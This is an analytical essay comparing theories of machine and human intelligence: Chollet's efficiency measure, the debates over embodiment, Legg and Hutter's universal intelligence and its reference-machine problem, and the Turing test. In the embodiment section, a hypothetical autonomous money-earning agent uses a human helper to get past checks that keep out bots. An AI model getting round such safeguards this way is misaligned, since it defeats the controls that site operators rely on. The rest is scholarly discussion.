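Chollet's measure doesn't require learners to improve at a constant rate, because it compares what each learner needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Suppose A reaches 90% in 10 hours and 99% in 100, while B takes 20 hours and 40. If they have the same priors, A is the more efficient learner at the 90% level and B at 99%. The result therefore depends on which level somebody chooses, but this is no stranger than one runner being faster over 100 metres and another over a marathon.

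Chen's other counterexample is that many studies find children learn better than adults, so by this definition intelligence declines with age, which he considers plainly contrary to what people mean by the word. It is less contrary than he suggests, because psychologists already accept that fluid ability falls with age while crystallized ability rises, as Pothos and Widdows note. IQ scores do not show this fall because they compare people with others of their own age. Still, Chollet's measure counts priors against a learner, so it might rank an ordinary six-year-old above the child's teacher on many tasks. Few people would accept that the child is more intelligent, even if they agreed that the child was learning very quickly.

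Chen also argues that AI would score far higher than humans because it can memorize hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. That is a measure of speed, whereas Chollet's formula gives a lower score to a system that needs more information. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples where a person needs five would score badly, however fast it learns from them. Chen also takes Chollet to assume unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet says unlimited data is one of the things that make skill worthless as evidence of intelligence.

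### Whether there is more to intelligence than learning

Gurevich agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. He reports that some critics say the definition leaves out creativity, and others say it leaves out emotional intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model could match the everyday idea of intelligence well, and has instead defined a concept he calls educability.

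*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) separates intelligence from learning altogether. Its example is a language model that reliably answers a certain kind of problem. With its adjustable numbers frozen and any randomness removed, the model is supposed to be unable to learn, but by the paper's definition it remains intelligent in that domain. A frozen model can still pick up a new task during a conversation, however, so its memory would also have to be wiped after every answer. With that change the example is a good test of intuitions, somewhat like the case of H.M., who kept his intelligence although he forgot each day's events. The paper treats Chollet's efficiency as a second dimension of intelligence, alongside current performance.

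Chollet's best answer to these objections is that a research definition doesn't have to cover everything "intelligence" means in ordinary use. Gurevich grants that AI needs a workable definition and calls Chollet's a good step. The answer meets the complaint that the definition leaves something out, provided nobody then reports a score on the narrower quantity as a measure of intelligence as a whole. The definition may also cover some of what it supposedly omits. A mathematician who proves a surprising theorem using only familiar methods hasn't obviously learned a new skill, but she has coped with a problem that her training did not prepare her for, which is what *GD* is meant to reflect.

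Pothos and Widdows reject more of the definition, since they think neither priors nor efficiency should matter. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues agree that efficiency should not matter. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who took one year.

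The two masters do have the same skill at chess, and Chollet would agree. But most people who heard about them would guess that the one who took a year would also learn bridge or Portuguese faster, and that is what they would mean by calling that player more intelligent. They might be wrong, as with the surgical trainee, but their guess is about something other than chess, so the masters' equal standard of play doesn't count against it.

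Pothos and Widdows's better argument is that agents differ in their bodies and histories, and the difficulty of estimating *P* supports it. Yet they also require an intelligent agent to be able to learn new skills, and that requirement is hard to separate from efficiency. A machine with a separate lookup table for every task that people now perform would have plenty of breadth. But if a new disease appeared, with forty known patients, there would be too few cases to fill a table. A machine that learns only from millions of cases could not learn this task until the epidemic was over, whereas a good doctor could learn it sooner.

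Efficiency matters here because new situations come with little data, so it is worth knowing whether a system can learn from forty cases, and perhaps from ten. That scarcity is a much weaker reason to think that a system that needs nine cases is more intelligent than one that needs ten, or that either should score lower for having read a medical textbook first.

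## Whether intelligence needs a body

Chollet's definition doesn't require a learner to have a body. The learner receives situations and returns responses, which a program reading patients' files could do as well as a doctor with eyes and hands. Many philosophers, roboticists and neuroscientists think this leaves out something essential. But people who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence:

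- The human body shapes human thought. Researchers can look for its influence in how people talk and in which problems they find easy.
- An agent can't become intelligent without a body. A system that became intelligent without ever having had one would refute this.
- An agent can't be intelligent without a body, whatever its past. A mind that went on reasoning after losing its body would be a counterexample.
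- An agent can't show its intelligence without a body. A tester can investigate this by changing how questions reach the test-taker and how the answers come back.

Evidence for the claim about human thought doesn't establish the others. A Scottish accent shows where someone learned English, but people learn English in other places too. (Anaxagoras, who held that hands made humans intelligent, was making a claim about how intelligence arises.)

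### Ideas that start in the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people construct abstract concepts from bodily experience. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), people do this through systematic metaphors. For example, English speakers talk about prices rising and about grasping an idea. The metaphor "more is up" makes sense to anyone who has watched a pile get higher, and people extend it consistently, so prices can also climb, fall or hit the floor.

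Pothos and Widdows find the same thing in quantum mechanics. Physicists took the ideas of wave and particle from things people can see and handle, and the parts of the theory that are hardest to understand are those with no bodily counterpart, such as superposition (roughly, a particle being in several states at once). This is a good example of the body's influence, but mathematics lets physicists calculate correctly with superposition every day without a comfortable picture of it.

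In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers separates strong theses about embodiment, which concern all thinking, from weak ones, which concern some of it, and finds the weak ones much more plausible. It is plausible that the concept *red* depends on the senses, but much less plausible that *two* does. Chalmers reports that in abstract fields such as mathematics, the evidence strongly favours mental representations that belong to no particular sense. Even if every human concept had a sensory basis, an AI system's concepts might not. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who believes that all human concepts do have one, allows for this possibility.

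### Robots without maps, and knowing what matters

In the 1980s, a typical mobile robot used its camera to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots without such a model. He connected sensors to motors in layers, where one layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) summarize his 1991 conclusion that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models merely make it more manageable.

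Brooks's robots are good evidence that getting around takes less central planning than engineers had assumed, but they are poor evidence about reasoning in general, because some problems can't be solved by looking. A robot that forgets where the doorway is can look again, but a mathematician needs a proof to know that there are infinitely many primes.

Dreyfus, who also wanted to explain skilled action without representations, made a more general argument in three chapters of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that machines could do any human work within twenty years. He thought engineers would automate the central nervous system long before they built flexible senses and limbs. The first of the three chapters, *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, asks what would happen to this plan if the work of the nervous system depended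 on the limbs. Dreyfus suggested that people differ from machines in having an "involved, self-moving, material body".

Part of Dreyfus's case concerns relevance. There are endless facts about any room, and someone changing a light bulb ignores nearly all of them, noticing the height of a chair but not its colour. A machine with a list of facts needs a rule to pick out the relevant ones, then another rule to decide when the first applies, and so on, much as in Ryle's regress. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they have bodies with needs, so a hungry person notices the bread on the table without following a rule.

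Dreyfus's argument works well against programs that apply explicit rules to lists of facts, as most AI programs did in 1972. The philosopher Evan Selinger thinks it applies only to such programs. Collins, a sociologist who debated the matter with both men, replies that Dreyfus often wrote as if he meant all computers. Selinger's narrower version has held up better, since a language model picks out what matters in a question using patterns it learned from text, without a list of relevance rules or bodily needs such as hunger.

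A shopper buying bread for a neighbour notices the bakery as readily as a hungry one does, so a system without a body may be able to rely on a sense of what matters borrowed from people who did get hungry. Ma and Narayanan similarly regard survival as one very difficult, long-lasting goal among others. They think a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could serve instead.

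### The hypothesis that general intelligence requires embodiment

In August 2025, a group of neuroscientists and engineers held a workshop on what AI researchers could learn from the brain. In their report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. They reason that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human behaviour is continuous with that of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the workshop, adds that brains evolved together with bodies and receive all their input from the outside world through them.

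These facts support the hypothesis only weakly. Every agreed example of intelligence is also alive and descends from the same ancestors, so the same reasoning would rule out any machine, with or without a body. Bakshi, who counts humans as the only example of general intelligence, admits that he is working from a sample of one. He proposes asking, for each supposed requirement, whether lacking it would prevent a system from acquiring abilities in some range of domains.

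Fellous and colleagues do offer such a reason. An agent that acts on its surroundings and sees the results can learn what its actions cause, and it receives rewards and punishments that mean something to it. This is a good argument for interaction, but whether it is also an argument for bodies depends on the definition of embodiment. They define it broadly enough to include a simulation, provided that it is autonomous, senses and acts on an environment, and keeps its identity over time. They also generally expect an embodied system to have a shape and physical limits.

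For Ma and Narayanan, embodiment means being present in physical space, and they deny that intelligence requires it. What it does require, they argue, is grounding, a consistent connection between symbols and things outside the symbols. They imagine a language model on a server that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain sum by a deadline, perhaps by selling code repairs. This agent has no shape, but it otherwise comes close to meeting the workshop's definition of an embodied system. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about what to call such an agent, since both want it to act and get feedback. (The agent also relies on a human helper to transfer money and get it past checks that keep out bots, so it borrows a body now and then.)

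### Reasoning with less of a body, or none

One argument that intelligence does not need a body is that the same function can run on different materials. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus attribute to Newell and Simon the idea that a brain and a computer, though quite different inside, can both be described abstractly as manipulating symbols by formal rules. Newell and Simon proposed that this is all general intelligence needs. Ma and Narayanan similarly point out that one can move a computation to another computer without changing the result.

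If this is right, intelligence doesn't need neurons. It might still need something to act with. A heart can be plastic, but it has to pump, and if part of the function of intelligence is to act on things and notice what happens, a silicon version must do that too. (Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, has a formal argument that one can't judge how intelligent software is apart from whatever runs it.)

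People with severe disabilities are better evidence, because they show which physical abilities intelligence doesn't require. In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. At sixty she had never used her hands and had learned about the world largely from people reading to her, yet she was highly intelligent and spoke fluently. The AI researcher Doug Lenat cited her case against Dreyfus. Her case is also a problem for Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the 2025 workshop, who asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it "has never grasped anything". Madeleine had never grasped anything either, but it would be odd to say she didn't know what the word meant.

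But Madeleine had a body that could feel hunger, touch and the pull of gravity, and a brain inherited from ancestors who used their hands. Helen Keller had touch, smell and taste, and Chalmers notes that she was not deaf and blind from birth. He knows of nobody born without any working senses, and thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. These cases show that intelligence is possible without sight, hearing or the use of the hands, but they can't show that it is possible without any senses or body at all.

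Language models have never had a body, yet one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, settled the cycle double cover conjecture. Adding a sense may not help such models much. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also handled images usually got equal or very similar marks in exams such as those for law school.

The standard reply is that these models learned from the writing of people with bodies. This reply needs a distinction that Collins (2004) draws in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*. A community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but an individual can learn the language without having such a body. Collins's own example is that he learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics fluently without being able to do much of what the physicists do.

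In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less than he thought, but maintained that a speaker needs only a vestigial body. Language models have since become fluent from text, which largely answers Selinger. Dreyfus objected instead that full understanding takes bodily engagement. In his view, a person who talks like a surgeon doesn't understand surgery without being able to tell thousands of cuts apart. That may well be true of surgery, but a theorem about networks involves no comparable manual skill.

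The reply about embodied writers is therefore correct, but it replaces the claim that a learner needs a body with the weaker claim that somebody in the learner's history must have had one. On Chalmers's account of how this connection might work, a model uses the name "Obama" because of a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to the man himself. Only a system that became generally intelligent without any human text would refute the weaker claim. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it is not a counterexample because it learned only Go.

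Language models also don't settle whether a mind could exist with no contact with the world, because they take in and produce text. Chalmers addresses that question by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental imagery. It could do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes and wonder what causes its thoughts, but it could not fully understand "red" or "dancing". He argues that such a being is possible because we can conceive of it and nothing known about thinking rules it out. He admits that this argument is far from conclusive, and it does lean heavily on what people can imagine. Still, it means that anyone who says all thinking needs a body must explain what the body contributes to proving a theorem about primes. Chalmers adds that Aristotle and Aquinas held that humans can't think without having had senses, but made an exception for God and the angels.

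### Pothos and Widdows's four elements

Pothos and Widdows propose that intelligence has four elements:

- Invention includes learning new skills, imagination, testing hypotheses and generalizing. Their example is penicillin, where Alexander Fleming saw the use of an accident.
- Inference means organizing simple thoughts and pieces of information into a complex whole.
- Self-awareness means that the agent can tell itself apart from its surroundings and knows the limits of its own understanding. They think science depends on this, because scientists set out to discover what they don't yet know.
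- Embodiment gives an agent needs, which drive its behaviour. It also limits how the agent can find things out, and supplies facts to check its beliefs against.

They credit chatbots with inference but doubt that they have the rest. Having no needs, they say, chatbots have no curiosity.

Pothos and Widdows state that intelligence "requires embodiment and knowledge of its embodiment". A few paragraphs earlier, they say that the notion of intelligence should not be tied to a particular embodiment, and should ideally cover agents with different bodies "or no embodiment at all". As written, the two statements conflict. An agent could need a body without needing a particular one, but if intelligence requires a body, an agent without one can't be intelligent.

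Their abstract introduces the four elements as ingredients of the most distinctive human accomplishments, such as symphonies and scientific theories. One way to resolve the contradiction is to apply the list only to those accomplishments, so that a bodiless agent could be intelligent in some other way. But then embodiment is no longer a requirement for intelligence in general, which is how they present it later.

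The other repair is to ask what embodiment is for. It is meant to supply needs and facts, but a body may not be the only source of either. Ma and Narayanan's agent must meet a deadline, and it learns whether its code fixes work by running them. If a deadline can serve as a need in the way hunger does, the fourth element, embodiment, becomes a requirement for goals and feedback, which a program on a server might meet. Self-awareness need not involve a body either. Juliani and colleagues, who connect consciousness with general intelligence, consider only information that an agent can use to reason and to guide what it says and does. An agent without a body could have that kind of access to the gaps in its knowledge.

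The second repair is better because it also fits their view that it shouldn't matter how an agent produces intelligent behaviour. Suppose two agents develop equally good theories of a new disease, and only one of them has a body. On that view the two agents are equally intelligent, but a strict embodiment requirement would disqualify the one without a body even though its theory is just as good.

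### What each claim would mean for a tester

If the body only shapes human thought, a tester can examine a system that has no body but has to choose the items carefully. A puzzle that people find easy because it resembles stacking blocks may be hard for something that has never handled a block. Typed questions may have the same problem, since the cognitive scientist Robert French has argued that they too can reveal whether the test-taker has lived with a human body.

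Suppose instead that an agent needs a body to become intelligent. The test can still be entirely written, because the claim is about the test-taker's past. A tester who believed the claim would be suspicious of a high score from a system that had never had a body, and would check whether it had practised the items or followed rules an engineer had prepared. If a thorough search found nothing of the kind, the tester should give up the claim.

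A tester who believes that intelligence requires a body can learn little from a test score, because they would judge a bodiless system unintelligent however well it did. Fellous and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. Testing this distinction would require a task that only the actual kind can do. Cracking an egg and separating the yolk, which Paton wants robots to manage, would be a bad choice, since a person without hands would fail it too. Learning how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it would be fairer, and the environment could be simulated.

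An agent needs a body to show its intelligence only in the very weak sense that every test requires some form of input and output. Chalmers's pure thinker could prove theorems without anyone knowing. If a test-taker has inputs and outputs, the tester has to find out which ones work. At sixty, Madeleine would have scored nothing on the Army Beta, which used pictures and pencils. In early 2025, Pothos and Widdows asked ChatGPT to draw a chessboard set up for a game, and it produced a stylish but inaccurate picture. They blamed its perception rather than its thinking. One way to check would have been to ask it to list the position of each piece in words.

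## Measures meant to apply to any agent

After finding inputs and outputs that work, a tester still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Psychologists make both choices with people in mind. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to base them on the mathematics of computation instead. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and its range includes every environment that a computer could simulate.

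### Every computable environment

In this scheme an agent is anything that receives signals and picks actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. After each action the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Rewards replace instructions because some agents can't understand instructions, which is also why animal trainers use treats. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

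The agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They then add up the agent's values:

universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth. (Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments.)

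Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but IQ testers would mark that wrong. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards preferring the simplest hypothesis on average, even if doing so sometimes fails. As an example of such a failure, they imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the 13th note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might have said no and survived.

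*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The argument from Occam's razor does have a gap, because the razor is advice about choosing between explanations of the same data. It doesn't follow that success in one world is worth about a thousand times as much as success in another whose program is ten bits longer.

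The definition matches ordinary judgment about Deep Blue, which gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random a tenth of the time, would score higher. But Legg and Hutter don't consider how an agent succeeds. A gigantic table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments, whereas Chollet's formula would give it a score near zero.

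AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human sense organs.

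### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", but it requires choosing a programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. Gurevich raised the same objection to Chollet's formula. Choosing a language is equivalent to choosing the machine that runs the program. Theorists call the machine they use for measuring complexity the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer if it has a suitable translation program.

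Suppose two such machines disagree about two environments:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2 bits, weight 1/4 | 5 bits, weight 1/32 |
| Environment B | 5 bits, weight 1/32 | 2 bits, weight 1/4 |

One agent earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, and another does the same in B. On machine 1, the first agent scores 1/4 and the second 1/32, so the first appears eight times as intelligent. On machine 2, the scores are reversed, although neither agent has changed.

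In this example, changing the machine shifts complexity by only 3 bits, but that changes the weights by a factor of eight, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The usual defence, that the machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, therefore doesn't help here either. Switching from metres to feet, by contrast, never changes which of two sticks is longer. Legg and Hutter admitted that relative intelligence could depend on the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as everyone used a simple machine.

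In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed that the measure depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine that they call it "entirely subjective". One of their proofs uses an environment in which the first action decides everything. The action that AIXI would take leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so the total in heaven is 1. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

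The same trick works on the agent. If AIXI's own calculations use a badly chosen machine, it may start out almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary routine leads to hell. It will then keep to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it. Since it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the belief is false. With a routine that predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI would do worse than someone guessing at random. A system that only makes predictions doesn't get stuck this way, because it sees the right answer after every guess, while an agent that acts sees only the results of what it did.

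Such machines are contrived to prove a point, and the theorems leave open whether all reasonable machines would rank agents in much the same order. It is hard to say which machines are reasonable. Markus Müller tried to identify natural ones by how easily machines can imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translation programs to and from an agreed standard. Leike and Hutter answer that this just moves the problem to choosing the standard. Requiring short translations may not exclude the bad machines either. By their figures, a machine that keeps AIXI to its routine until the expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum can imitate the standard one with only 10 extra bits, though translation in the other direction takes more.

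### The anytime test

Nobody can administer Legg and Hutter's definition as a test, because it includes infinitely many environments, some of which never end, and no procedure can compute *K*. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test is "not straightforward". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system, of any intelligence or speed. The examiner could stop the test at any moment and still have an estimate, and a longer test would give a better one.

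To do this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had to alter the definition considerably. One problem was the cap on total reward. In their example, a robot sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. The matching button earns 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Half of the total possible reward therefore depends on the first press, before the robot can have learned what the buttons do. They also wanted environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average and no action can permanently trap the agent in high or low rewards. This happens to rule out the environment that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI, but it doesn't stop environments A and B from changing places.

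They also replaced *K* with the kind of computable measure that the C-Test used. This measure, devised by Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gets 20 + 10 = 30.

The test begins with very simple environments and adapts their complexity and speed to the agent's performance. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains that the final score depends on how far the agent gets in complexity and speed, and is no longer an average over all environments. Complex environments therefore matter more than they do in Legg and Hutter's sum, where their weights are minute.

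### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

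Each exercise took place on a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around it, each repeating a fixed pattern, and left rewards in the cells they visited, positive for Good and negative for Evil. The test-taker could see the whole network but had to work out which character was Good and then, ideally, stay close to it. The seven exercises ranged from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps. At about 4 seconds a step, a person needed a little over 20 minutes for all 350 steps.

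The researchers generated 20 tests and gave each one to a different person and to the program. People saw coloured squares on a screen and chose their moves with a mouse, while the program received the contents of the cells as data. For people, the symbols for Good and Evil were deliberately meaningless, so the researchers ruled out a skull and crossbones. A green circle with an upward arrow marked a positive reward.

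Scores could range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random play. People averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant. Twenty people is a small sample, but at the 95% level the reported statistics are compatible with a human advantage of about 0.05 at most. Both did worse as the patterns of Good and Evil became more complex, and the program's decline was more consistent.

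Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, let alone as intelligent as a university researcher, and decided that the test was probably not general enough. Part of the problem was that the program had far more practice than the people it was compared with. The researchers had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in random environments with episodes of 10,000 steps. Even at one episode per session, that comes to 4 billion steps, compared with 350 for each person. Chollet would say that the developers had produced part of the program's skill through this practice, although they used it only to choose two numbers.

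They were more worried about the environments. Weights that favour short programs fill a test with very simple patterns and leave no room for rich interaction. Good and Evil, for example, never reacted to anything the test-taker did. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a longer report in Spanish, gives the universal weighting as one reason people were not especially good at the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted future tests to give more weight to building on earlier knowledge, social abilities and environments that respond. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later added that the prototype had no noise and did not adapt to the test-taker. They thought it may still have been universal, since both kinds of test-taker did the same task through suitable interfaces, but that it failed to measure intelligence properly.

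These explanations are sensible, but the researchers doubted the test because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, not because of anything in the mathematics. Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that people might do no better than some learning algorithms, and had not considered this an objection to their definition.

Chen borrows a useful rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A scientific concept may differ from the everyday one it replaces, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, but it should still fit most of the cases in which people used the old word. By that rule, the researchers were entitled to reject a test that couldn't distinguish a person from Q-learning. But this made human judgment about who is intelligent part of the standard, even though the exercises contained nothing about human life. The proposed additions would also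 favour humans, who are unusually good at learning from others.

### Software and whatever runs it

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's result. Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers make a similar mistake, which he calls "computational dualism", when they treat software as a mind and hardware as its body.

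Bennett distinguishes a program, *f*₁, from the interpreter that runs it, *f*₂, and the surroundings in which it pursues goals, *f*₃. The outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so success depends on how the interpreter executes the program. A program that plays excellent chess on one processor may do nothing on another. Bennett therefore regards any claim about how well the program performs by itself as subjective.

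He is right about programs, but a tester can examine the program and its interpreter together, just as testers always examine a person's mind together with the brain. This doesn't solve the problem for universal intelligence, because the reference machine is part of the measuring instrument, and even a complete inspection of the test-taker's hardware wouldn't show which reference machine to use.

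Bennett proposes replacing simplicity with "weakness". He describes the agent as part of its environment, and a task as a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A learner that has seen some examples should adopt the weakest rule that fits them, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Suppose a machine accepts the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and refuses 3. "It accepts even numbers" is weaker than "it accepts powers of two", because it allows more numbers. A rule's weakness depends on what it permits, while its apparent simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Bennett claims that using weakness lets him state objective upper limits on intelligence.

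The claim assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that any other weighting would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weighting is also a choice, and people who want to know how an agent will do on the tasks it is likely to meet have no reason to make it. The number of tasks also depends on the vocabulary available for describing situations. Bennett's limit applies to a vocabulary that leaves nothing out, and he grants that no real system can have one.

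### No free lunch, and Chollet's human frame

Equal weights cause another problem. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods have the same average performance over all possible problems if each problem counts equally. For example, suppose a method must guess the third digit of a binary sequence from the first two, and is tested on all eight possible sequences. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another, so every rule gets exactly four of the eight right. One method can therefore be better than another only if some problems count for more.

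Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because their measure doesn't give all environments equal weight. This is correct, but it means one agent can be more intelligent than another only because of the weights, and the weights depend on the reference machine.

Chollet uses the theorem to question how general human intelligence is, and he thinks it is quite specialised. People can quickly find close to the shortest route through a few points on a map, apparently by relying on perception. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest point. They are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions.

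Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at running would tend to be good at swimming and throwing too, so a set of athletic tests would produce a general factor much like *g*. Yet the fittest person alive couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies and minds can do far more than evolution selected them for, such as swim the Channel or learn linear algebra, but he considers both highly specialised compared with everything a body or a mind might conceivably have to do.

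He concludes from this that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary. Any measure needs a scope, he argues, and the tasks relevant to humans are currently the only scope that people can meaningfully approach and assess. He adds that nobody would recognise a system as intelligent if its scope did not overlap with the human one.

He is right that a measure needs a scope, and Leike and Hutter's theorems give him more support than he claims. But it doesn't follow that the scope has to be human, and his own evidence counts against this. Experimenters set people the longest-route puzzles, scored their answers and found that a simple rule could beat them. They were measuring performance on a task for which humans are badly suited. Engineers likewise test submarines at depths that would kill any swimmer, and a computer can quickly check whether a set of four-dimensional shapes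 fits into a box, although nobody can picture the result.

A biologist could also base the test's scope on an octopus's life on the seabed, set problems that involve getting crabs out of crevices, and rank octopuses or diving robots by how quickly they learned to solve them. A human would have chosen the problems, but the test would not use human abilities as the standard.

Chollet might answer that tasks are relevant to humans if people take an interest in them, which would include crabs in crevices. The claim would then be true but would rule out very little, since people can take an interest in tasks that none of them can do. A better defence is that he wants to guide research towards AI with a human kind of generality. A human scope is right for comparing a machine with people, because people must be able to attempt the tasks, but comparing two diving robots doesn't require that.

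A limited scope also makes some rankings independent of the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. On a finite list of tasks, one agent can easily be ahead on all of them. If the task is to find long routes, and a program finds a longer one than a person on each of fifty maps, no reweighting of the maps can put the person ahead. The fifty maps are a definite scope even though people are bad at the task.

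## Tests by written conversation

The best-known test of machine intelligence openly uses a human as the standard. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart.

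*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure of 30% of interrogators fooled within five minutes was a prediction about the machines of the year 2000, though people sometimes treat it as part of the test's criterion. Hernández-Orallo says that Turing meant the whole game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that people have misread it as an actual test ever since. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, used it as one.

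Turing chose typing because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, even if engineers could make it just like human skin. The rules keep the interrogator from seeing, touching or hearing the contestants. This removes most of the body from the test's interface, though a contestant still has to read and type. The test's content is still human, since the interrogator may ask about almost anything people do, and so is its scale, since the machine has to seem as human as a person does.

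### How writing came to stand for intelligence

Pothos and Widdows see Turing's line between physical and intellectual capacities as part of an older habit of judging minds by what they write. The Chinese civil service examinations were entirely written. The French baccalauréat and the German Abitur, which were formalised in the early 1800s, kept some oral and practical parts, but British qualifications came to rely on writing alone. In 1854 Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan wrote the report that led to the British civil service examinations. They wanted merit to replace patronage, and "a proper distinction between mechanical and intellectual labour". Someone would vouch in person for a candidate's character and physical fitness, while written papers would test intellect.

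Pothos and Widdows find the same preference in science. In ancient times, Archimedes' screw would have counted as scientific work. By the 1600s, teachers presented Robert Hooke's mechanics as part of his science, but not his gear-cutting machines.

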